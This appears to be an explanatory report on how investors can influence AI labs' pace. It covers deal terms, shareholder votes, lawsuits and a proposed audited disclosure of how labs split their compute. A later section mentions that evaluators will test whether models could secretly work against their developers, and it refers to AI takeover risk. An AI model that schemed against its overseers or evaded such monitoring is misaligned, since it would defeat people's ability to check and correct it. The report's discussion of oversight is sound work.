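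### Has any investor made money depend on safety?

None of the published terms of these deals makes money or chips depend on a safety test or a slower schedule. A private contract could contain such a condition, and so could the blacked-out passages in Amazon's letter.

One of those passages defines a "Specified Event". OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days of its senior managers learning of such an event, and the letter allows for the event to end later. A serious safety incident or a lawsuit by Microsoft would fit that description. Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon, so a lawsuit seems the more likely concern, but this is a guess.

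Without an explicit safety condition, an investor that became worried after signing might still have to pay. Amazon could have refused to pay if some of OpenAI's statements about its business had become untrue in a way that caused a "material adverse effect". A catastrophic accident might have qualified, but Delaware courts rarely find that one party's troubles are bad enough to release the other. Poor safety test results alone almost certainly wouldn't have been enough.

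An investor who wanted a safety condition could adapt the usual contract by promising, for example, $10 billion once an evaluator chosen by both sides confirms that the lab has met a written security standard. A failed test should delay the payment rather than cancel it, because a lab about to lose $10 billion for good would have a strong reason to hide bad results or pressure the evaluator. The contract should also specify whether the lab may keep training during the delay, since it could otherwise continue with money from other sources.

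Even a well-written condition depends on the investor's willingness to enforce it. Amazon's letter let Amazon waive the conditions on its own payments, and the two companies could amend anything else by agreement. Nobody outside the deal could enforce the letter. A safety condition in a similar contract would protect the public only as long as the investor preferred safety to owning the shares, and Amazon bought its shares well before it had to.

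The lab may also find the money elsewhere. Investors wanted more of OpenAI's 2025 funding round than the company had planned to sell, so a fund that insisted on a safety test could easily have lost its place to one that didn't. A condition would be stronger if several large investors demanded it together, or if the lab were short of cash.

A condition on chips could be harder to avoid than one on money. Anthropic books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a cloud company that released new capacity only after a security review could delay a training run in a way a hesitant investor couldn't. But the lab might have spare chips from other suppliers, and the cloud company would lose sales while it waited. The cloud company would also need to write the condition into the contract at the start, because holding back chips it had already promised could let the lab sue for breach of contract.

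## Using votes, share sales and lawsuits

Most investors never negotiate terms like Amazon's or SoftBank's. If they think a lab is spending too much on compute or developing models too fast, they can press its leaders in private, vote at shareholder meetings, sell their shares or sue. Investors have tried all of these at AI companies. They have had more success in changing who runs a company, or which committee oversees it, than in changing what it spends.

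### Investors and staff at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard about it minutes before the public did.

Microsoft and venture funds such as Thrive Capital spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. Some investors also looked into suing, but their legal position was weak because they had invested in a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, on terms that put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. The pressure failed at first, and on Sunday night the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch.

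Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors stepped down. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to let Altman return.

The investors' influence is hard to separate from the employees', because each made the other's threat more credible. The staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had jobs for them. The firing had also put in doubt a purchase of employees' shares that Thrive was about to lead, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The investors would probably have achieved less if the staff had accepted Shear, since the directors held out against investors all weekend and gave in only after the letter.

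Microsoft was also an unusual investor. It had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it, so OpenAI's researchers could have continued much of their work there. A pension fund with as much invested in OpenAI couldn't have offered them that.

WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or pace. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Whatever the board's reasons, the investors wanted Altman back as chief executive and didn't publicly ask him to change how fast OpenAI trained models.

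### What shareholders have asked for

At a listed company, shareholders can put their own proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Under US rules, someone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year can submit one, and smaller holders can if they have held their shares longer. Most proposals are only requests, so the board can lawfully ignore them even if they pass. Companies can also exclude proposals about ordinary business decisions, probably including any proposal to set a training budget.

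The table lists the main AI proposals at the four big technology companies. The vote results come from Microsoft (2025), Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), *Meta AGM Results* and two investor networks, PRI and ICCR.

| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.3% |
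| Alphabet, 2025 | Independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Independent assessment of ways to limit AI misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI for the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water used in developing AI | 1.5% |
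| Amazon, 2025 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's demand for power | 20.1% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | 11.8%, without the founders' shares |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's demand for power | 18.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 9.9% |
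| Meta, 2026 | Report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 10.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | Proposal on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Assessment of its checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% |

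None of these proposals called on a company to spend less on compute or delay a model. A shareholder might use the climate and water proposals to question how many data centres a company is building, but those proposals called only for information.

Average shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) attributes a similar decline in support for climate and energy proposals to disappointing results and a political backlash. Glass Lewis says shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

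Support from a well-known investor doesn't necessarily win a proposal many votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, supported a 2026 proposal asking Alphabet to report on how it oversees the handling of users' and cloud customers' data. The proposal got 6% of the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 40 other investors, together managing $1.15 trillion, also supported it. But they held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company.

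### What the companies did afterwards

Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case in which a proposal may have influenced the company, which acted before the vote. But Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee earlier in 2025, when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust, and this better explains the decision. SHARE, a Canadian investor group that filed the oversight proposal for a church pension plan, complained that the board had also removed human rights from its audit committee's duties in October, leaving no committee clearly responsible for AI's effects on human rights.

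Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some cloud services in September 2025, three months before shareholders voted on whether the company should review customers' misuse of its products. GeekWire reports that Microsoft acted after finding evidence to support a Guardian investigation into surveillance of Palestinians. Shareholders may have added to the pressure, but the investigation seems to have mattered much more.

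The same proposal was on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. Its 56 filers held more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million for the previous year's group, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists the other three proposals, which concerned climate disclosure, data operations in conflict areas, and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive. None of the proposals addressed how much to spend on AI, even though Microsoft invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

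Amazon has kept some shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed with it on five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. The SEC then stopped reviewing such requests, and in 2026 none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote. PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* describes a campaign to vote against the directors whom some shareholders blamed for this.

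Shareholder proposals may soon become harder to submit. In September 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, proposed ending the agency's oversight of them and leaving it to state officials. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to keep its existing ownership thresholds for another year. Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, had asked it to do so.

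People who live near planned data centres have had more effect on construction than shareholders have. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had recently scrapped multibillion-dollar projects after local opposition. At the time, more than a dozen investors were still trying to get the three companies to publish detailed figures for water and power use.

### How founders' votes change the result

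Suppose founders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal, while 60% of the other votes support it. The proposal gets 60% of 49%, or about 29%. In general:

support = *p* × (1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the founders' share of the votes cast and *p* is the proportion of the remaining votes in favour. If *f* is more than half, the proposal fails even if everyone else supports it.

Subtracting insiders' votes from the total gives an estimate of how much support a proposal had among outside shareholders. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on each proposal, of which 8.36 billion came from ten-vote shares, held almost entirely by insiders. The AI data proposal received 1.51 billion votes in favor, which is 12.2% of the total but 37.6% of the remaining 4.01 billion. This estimate assumes that insiders cast all their votes against the proposal, because Alphabet doesn't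 publish results by class of share. *Meta AGM Results* makes the same adjustment for Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

| 2026 proposal | As counted | Estimate without insiders' votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Alphabet, one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
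| Meta, one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Founders' votes decided whether these companies would give every share one vote, but the AI proposals would have failed even without them. AI proposals have also failed at Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder holds a majority of the votes. A shareholder who wants slower development would therefore have to win over many other shareholders before the founders' control became the main obstacle.

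Both obstacles apply at Anthropic. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so a proposal they oppose can get at most 49.9%. If the one-year rule stays in place, someone who first bought shares in the November offering will have to wait until late 2027 to submit a proposal.

### Selling over spending plans

When an investor sells shares on the stock market, the money comes from another investor, so the company has as much cash to spend on compute as before. A lower share price can still hurt the company by making employees paid in shares poorer and raising money more expensive. If a company wants to raise $80 billion, as Alphabet planned to do in 2026, a 20% fall in its share price means it has to issue 25% more shares.

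Shares in Alphabet and Meta have fallen after each company announced higher spending, and neither cut its plans in response. In February 2025 Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, partly because its cloud business had grown less than investors expected. It spent $91.4 billion that year, and in February 2026 it announced plans to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, about double its 2025 spending.

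Meta's shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, after it raised its minimum spending forecast for the year and warned that spending would grow by notably more in 2026. A tax charge of nearly $16 billion had also reduced its profit that quarter. Three months later, Meta forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, at least 59% more than in 2025. This time the shares rose about 10%, because Meta also forecast strong sales. Investors evidently accept spending on AI as long as they expect it to pay off.

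Share sales probably helped change Meta's plans in 2022. Its shares lost about 70% of their value in the first ten months of the year. Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter was a shareholder, wrote an open letter asking Meta to cut its capital spending to $25 billion a year and its staff costs by a fifth. Meta instead announced plans for $34 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2023, and the shares fell 24% in a day. It laid off 11,000 people in November and by February had lowered its planned capital spending to between $30 billion and $33 billion. Zuckerberg had enough votes to overrule the other shareholders, so the share price seems to have mattered to him. But Meta's revenue was also shrinking, which would have led most managers to cut costs.

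Alphabet was in a much stronger position in 2025. Its net income rose 32% to $132.2 billion, so it could pay for more data centres without asking shareholders for money. But shareholders received less through buybacks, which fell 27%.

Share sales can also discourage a slowdown. After Dario Amodei called for one in September 2026, several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. Many people's savings therefore depended on development continuing quickly.

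By November some investors were less enthusiastic about spending on chips. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that recent weakness in chip and infrastructure shares could mean the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost". If investors stay less enthusiastic, suppliers might find it harder to finance new data centres for labs, as Nvidia did when its shareholders objected to the size of its guarantee for OpenAI. That would slow labs mainly by raising the price of compute.

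### What shareholders can win in court

Shareholders who sue over AI usually claim that the company misled them. In an ordinary US securities fraud case, they have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. If they win or settle, they get money, but the company can keep training models.

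Alphabet settled such a claim for $350 million in 2024. Shareholders alleged that it had kept quiet about a software flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ social network, while its filings still described security problems as something that might happen. An AI lab might face a similar claim if it told investors only that its models could break into other companies' systems when one already had.

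Investors have also sued over AI spending. In January 2026 bondholders filed a proposed class action in a New York state court against Oracle, which supplies data centres to OpenAI. They alleged that when Oracle sold them $18 billion of bonds, it failed to disclose how much more it would soon need to borrow for AI infrastructure.

If a prospectus was materially false, people who bought shares in the public offering have an easier case than other shareholders because they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But their damages depend on how far the shares fell below the offer price. A buyer who paid $83 for Anthropic shares could claim at most $10 a share after selling them at $73, and would have no loss to claim if they still held the shares at $126.

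Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, with any money going to the company. One such suit led to Alphabet's risk committee. Pension funds accused Alphabet's directors of exposing it to antitrust penalties, and in the 2025 settlement the company also agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. In PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, supporters of the AI oversight proposal cited a derivative settlement with Alphabet as a warning of what poor AI governance could cost. The committee is a more concrete result than any of the AI proposals has achieved, but the case wasn't about AI, and the settlement didn't limit Alphabet's AI spending.

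No shareholder is known to have sued OpenAI or Anthropic over how its directors balance profit against its public benefit. Before Anthropic listed, few shareholders owned enough of either company to bring such a case.

Other lawsuits come from people who aren't investors. When Anthropic listed, a coalition of advocacy groups was suing it, alleging that it and other developers had knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI have settled claims that chatbots harmed children. Such cases could change a lab's behaviour more than a shareholder suit, because a court might order the lab to stop doing something. But they aren't investor oversight, because shareholders have no say in what the plaintiffs demand, even though they pay part of the cost.

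### Which investors want a slowdown

Some investors have publicly favoured slower development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because they were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. No leading lab announced a pause in response.

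Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported "deliberate pacing" in September 2026 so developers could make sure AI stays under human control. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he also said a handful of companies shouldn't control AI. Microsoft owns shares in both leading independent labs, so his view could have some influence on them. He didn't say that Microsoft would make money or chips conditional on such pacing.

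Marc Andreessen, whose firm is an investor in OpenAI, takes the opposite view. In a 2023 manifesto he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", arguing that AI could prevent many deaths. He also sits on Meta's board and won 95.9% of the vote for his seat in 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sided with Donald Trump, who had argued that a slowdown would help China. Nvidia has a commercial reason to want development to continue, because it sells chips used for AI.

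Others doubted the labs' motives. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposals self-serving because a slowdown would protect the leading companies from new competitors. David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House adviser on AI, said the labs should slow their own work if their unreleased models were truly dangerous, but shouldn't seek special treatment from regulators. Neither objection settles whether the models are dangerous, and a slowdown could reduce the risk even if it also protected the leading labs' profits.

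Anthropic had publicly raised the idea of a slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to list its shares. The slowdown would depend on its peers around the world agreeing and on someone being able to enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recounts that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Investors bought the shares in November anyway. Many of them may have agreed with the fund manager Gene Munster, who compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200 and said there was "no way these companies are going to measurably back off".

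Munster's reason was that each lab would lose out by slowing down alone. This matters less to an investor that owns shares in several labs. Suppose a pause costs one lab $10 billion in profit and $8 billion of that goes to its rival. An investor with 5% of the first lab loses $500 million, but one with 5% of both loses only $100 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them less reason than a single-lab investor to oppose a pause at one of them. If both labs paused, though, these companies could also lose sales of chips and cloud services. Arranging a joint pause could breach competition law, which is one reason Amodei asked the US government to help the labs coordinate. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes this plan.

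## Checking whether a lab has slowed down

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. It isn't clear whether this is the same pretraining run whose delay Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus. To judge how much the delay slows Anthropic down, a shareholder would need to know how much compute its researchers are using in the meantime, and for what.

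### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic's accounts probably won't show whether it has slowed down. Results for the fourth quarter will come out in 2027, perhaps after the run has started, and will combine the weeks of delay with the weeks before it. If they are like earlier results, they will also give a single figure for all compute.

A lab's spending on research compute is measured in dollars, so it depends on the price of chip-hours as well as the number used. If a lab's researchers use 30% more chip-hours and the lab pays 30% less for each, its spending falls by 9%, which an investor could easily mistake for a cutback.

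Even with an up-to-date count of chip-hours, investors couldn't tell whether a lab had slowed down without also knowing what the chips were used for. A lab that moves 50,000 chips from pretraining to experiments on new training methods pays the same bill, but it delays one model and may speed up the next.

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to ask Anthropic for more information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales bring in over two fifths of Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic doesn't disclose what it earns through each company or what it pays them. Those figures would help investors assess Anthropic's finances, but wouldn't show how fast it was developing models.

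Professional investors have the same difficulty. In September, the fund manager Invesco wrote in *Are we slowing down AI progress?* that it had "comparatively little insight" into how much labs spend on compute or how much each user consumes. Anthropic has since published its total spending, but OpenAI hasn't.

### A proposal to publish the split

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor check the figures. Labs would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project, the research group Dean and Larsen write for, had already suggested compute allocation requirements in *How to pace the US frontier*.

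This is only a proposal, which Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. In a post with the same title, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They want competitors and the public to be able to trust a lab that says it is slowing down, and they hope lawmakers will use the system if pacing later becomes compulsory. Investors aren't the proposal's main audience.

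A lab would start by logging every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also identify the code and data used and any jobs or AI agents it launched. For a customer's request, it would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab later trains on the exchange. Accountants and engineers tend to mix up inference that serves customers with inference that generates attempts for reinforcement learning, but the log would separate them by linking each job to a customer or a researcher.

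Next, the lab would convert hours on different chips into a common unit. A common choice is the H100-equivalent, which *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines by comparing a chip's processing performance with that of Nvidia's H100. The conversion rate can change the result. If a lab uses a million hours on one type of chip for research and a million on another for customers, research takes 50% of compute when the two chips count equally, but 40% when the customers' chips count for 1.5 times as much. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish their conversion rates.

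The lab would then sort the jobs, using both AI and human judgment. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that helps with these. The lab would also estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks that weren't yet running.

Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, with figures as percentages of all compute. The 1% in the second column is what remains after subtracting the other published shares from 100%.

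| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer use that the lab also trains on | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer use | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows together give the capabilities share, which is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of any lab.

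Labs might publish such a table every two weeks, along with their methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe perhaps 30 projects that they hadn't counted as capabilities work, chosen at random but with bigger projects more likely to be picked.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that labs publish under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. They want to move it as soon as possible to a document that carries real legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. The move could be the most useful part of the plan for investors, because shareholders in a listed lab could then sue over a materially false figure, and the chief executive and directors would have a strong reason to check it before signing.

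### Auditing a lab that has reason to cheat

Outsiders already have trouble checking the claims labs publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers. Readers could directly verify only 21% of the claims using the information released with them.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor of compute would need to check that the chips it can see are doing what the lab claims, and make sure that the lab isn't using any others.

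Financial accounts could help investors detect computing that a lab has left out of its log. If suppliers billed the lab for 10 million chip-hours and its log shows 9 million, the lab has to explain the difference. But a lab could have another company's model do some of its research. The other company would record that work as serving a customer, and the lab would report less research than it was doing.

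Dean and Larsen worry most about this use of outside compute and about mislabelled capabilities work. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because staff with a target to meet tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. The proposed remedy is to make labs state explicitly that they are doing neither. Executives might still lie, or employees might hide work from them.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if labs were under heavy pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, so it is less trustworthy than an error rate measured in real audits. If it means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reported. An auditor could catch a lab that claimed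 20% and used 66%, but couldn't tell whether a lab had gone slightly over a 15% cap.

### What a share hides

Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20% immediately reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3, but labs keep adding chips. The table shows what happens if total compute starts at 100 units and triples every year.

| | At the cut | A year later | Two years later |
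| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Capabilities research at 66% | 66 | 198 | 594 |
| Capabilities research at 20% | 20 | 60 | 180 |

Capabilities research gets back to its old level of 66 units after about 13 months:

months = 12 × ln(3.3) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 13

Anthropic's spending on compute roughly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, so tripling isn't an extreme assumption, though spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips. If total compute quadruples each year, the old level returns in about ten months.

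The slowdown still leaves the lab 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been, but the delay happens only once, and capabilities compute then grows as fast as before. To keep it at 20 units, the lab would have to cut the capabilities share again, to 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two. An investor who saw only a steady 20% in every disclosure could wrongly think that capabilities compute had stopped growing.

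Better algorithms shorten the delay. Developers can make models more capable by using more compute or using it more efficiently (Barnett, 2025). If better algorithms also triple what each unit of compute can do every year, the lab returns to its old level of effective compute in about six and a half months. The cut would probably slow the search for better algorithms too, since researchers need compute for experiments. If the yearly gain fell to 1.5 times, the lab would need about nine and a half months.

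Lifland wants pacing to cover research as well as big training runs, because researchers who keep improving algorithms during a delay build up what he calls a "software overhang". Progress could then jump when the lab trains the model. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Anthropic's delay until January has this weakness, although the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related teams and is moving more than 100 other employees.

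Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

An absolute limit on compute would avoid the problem with limits set as a share of it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for research and development. Such a cap is harder on a fast-growing lab, and an auditor checking it has to know how much compute the lab has as well as how the lab divides it.

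Because compute brings diminishing returns, large cuts in compute may also slow progress less than their size suggests, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. That is reassuring for an investor who worries about competition, but someone who wants a long slowdown has to ask for a very deep cut.

### Objections to the proposal

Capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research. A method for making an AI agent follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all. They accept that many cases will be borderline, but think the exact line matters little as long as a lab can't make large capability gains with compute it has put in another category. The rule makes cheating harder, but it could also discourage some valuable safety work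 by counting it against a lab's capabilities allowance.

IFP, a think tank, would instead first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage labs to move resources out of them only once they passed a set threshold. This would interfere less with harmless research, but an auditor would have to judge risk as well as count chip-hours.

Protecting the lab's secrets is another difficulty. A rival that saw even broad percentages every two weeks might notice when a big training run began, and the auditor would see far more. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that might help, because it checks a lab's work in a closed environment and releases only a report in an agreed format.

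Such equipment may take a while. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, concludes in his review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready. However, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or in the near future. Both could be right, because an auditor invited by a lab can read its logs and question its staff, while rival governments would need something that works even if neither trusts the other.

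Customers' privacy limits what auditors can check. Some customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the lab doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen would leave those transcripts out of the log and record only details such as the account, the model and the number of tokens. But a lab might then hide research among traffic that nobody can read.

Labs would also have to pay for the logging, the sorting and the auditors. They already measure customers' use to bill for it, and AI could do much of the sorting, so the cost may be modest next to that of the compute. Shifting compute to customers could have a much larger financial effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, the lab ends up with about two and a half times as much compute for customers, which helps investors only if customers want to buy it at a good price. Larsen and Dean also argue that regulation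 would be quicker to write and more workable if labs had already built and tested the logging and auditing system.

### The outside checks that labs have accepted

The best independent evidence on any lab's pace so far comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's plausible range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down during METR's review.

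METR measured results rather than compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. He didn't mention compute records, though his list may not have been complete. The unreleased models mattered a great deal because, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump.

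Investors could read the report two weeks before Anthropic listed, but Anthropic had removed a lot from it, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those may be good reasons, but the removals left investors unable to check the part of the report that would help them judge whether the acceleration will continue.

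OpenAI has suggested another measure of results, a model's perplexity after pretraining. It published how its own models had improved on this measure over time and asked other labs to do the same, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A score of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But a lab could hold perplexity steady and still make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

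Both labs have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a lab for a longer period. Amodei made this promise in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators at Anthropic are supposed to have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and to publish their findings independently, subject to some confidentiality and security limits.

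Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. It isn't clear whether the evaluation has begun. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Investors relying on Accenture's findings would need to consider that conflict. Access to Anthropic's systems could include compute records, but the published descriptions don't guarantee this.

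OpenAI is further along, having signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These evaluators can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and models at various stages of training, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says they get less than the employee-level access that Altman promised.

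The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI's published list of materials doesn't include records of how it divides its compute. Evaluators with source code and access to researchers might still learn a lot about this, but nobody has asked them to report on it.

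The White House accord of September 2026 is looser still. President Trump presented it to the labs as voluntary, and it encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva. Soon after the accord, it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. OpenAI says its November agreements meet its commitments under the accord, which would mean that outside checking of OpenAI has begun.

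Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Under the November terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

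Apollo plans to publish two reports, and the terms it has described don't include a separate version for investors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's private investors will therefore probably get the same edited reports as everyone else, unless their own contracts entitle them to more. If Apollo's four months inside OpenAI began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027.
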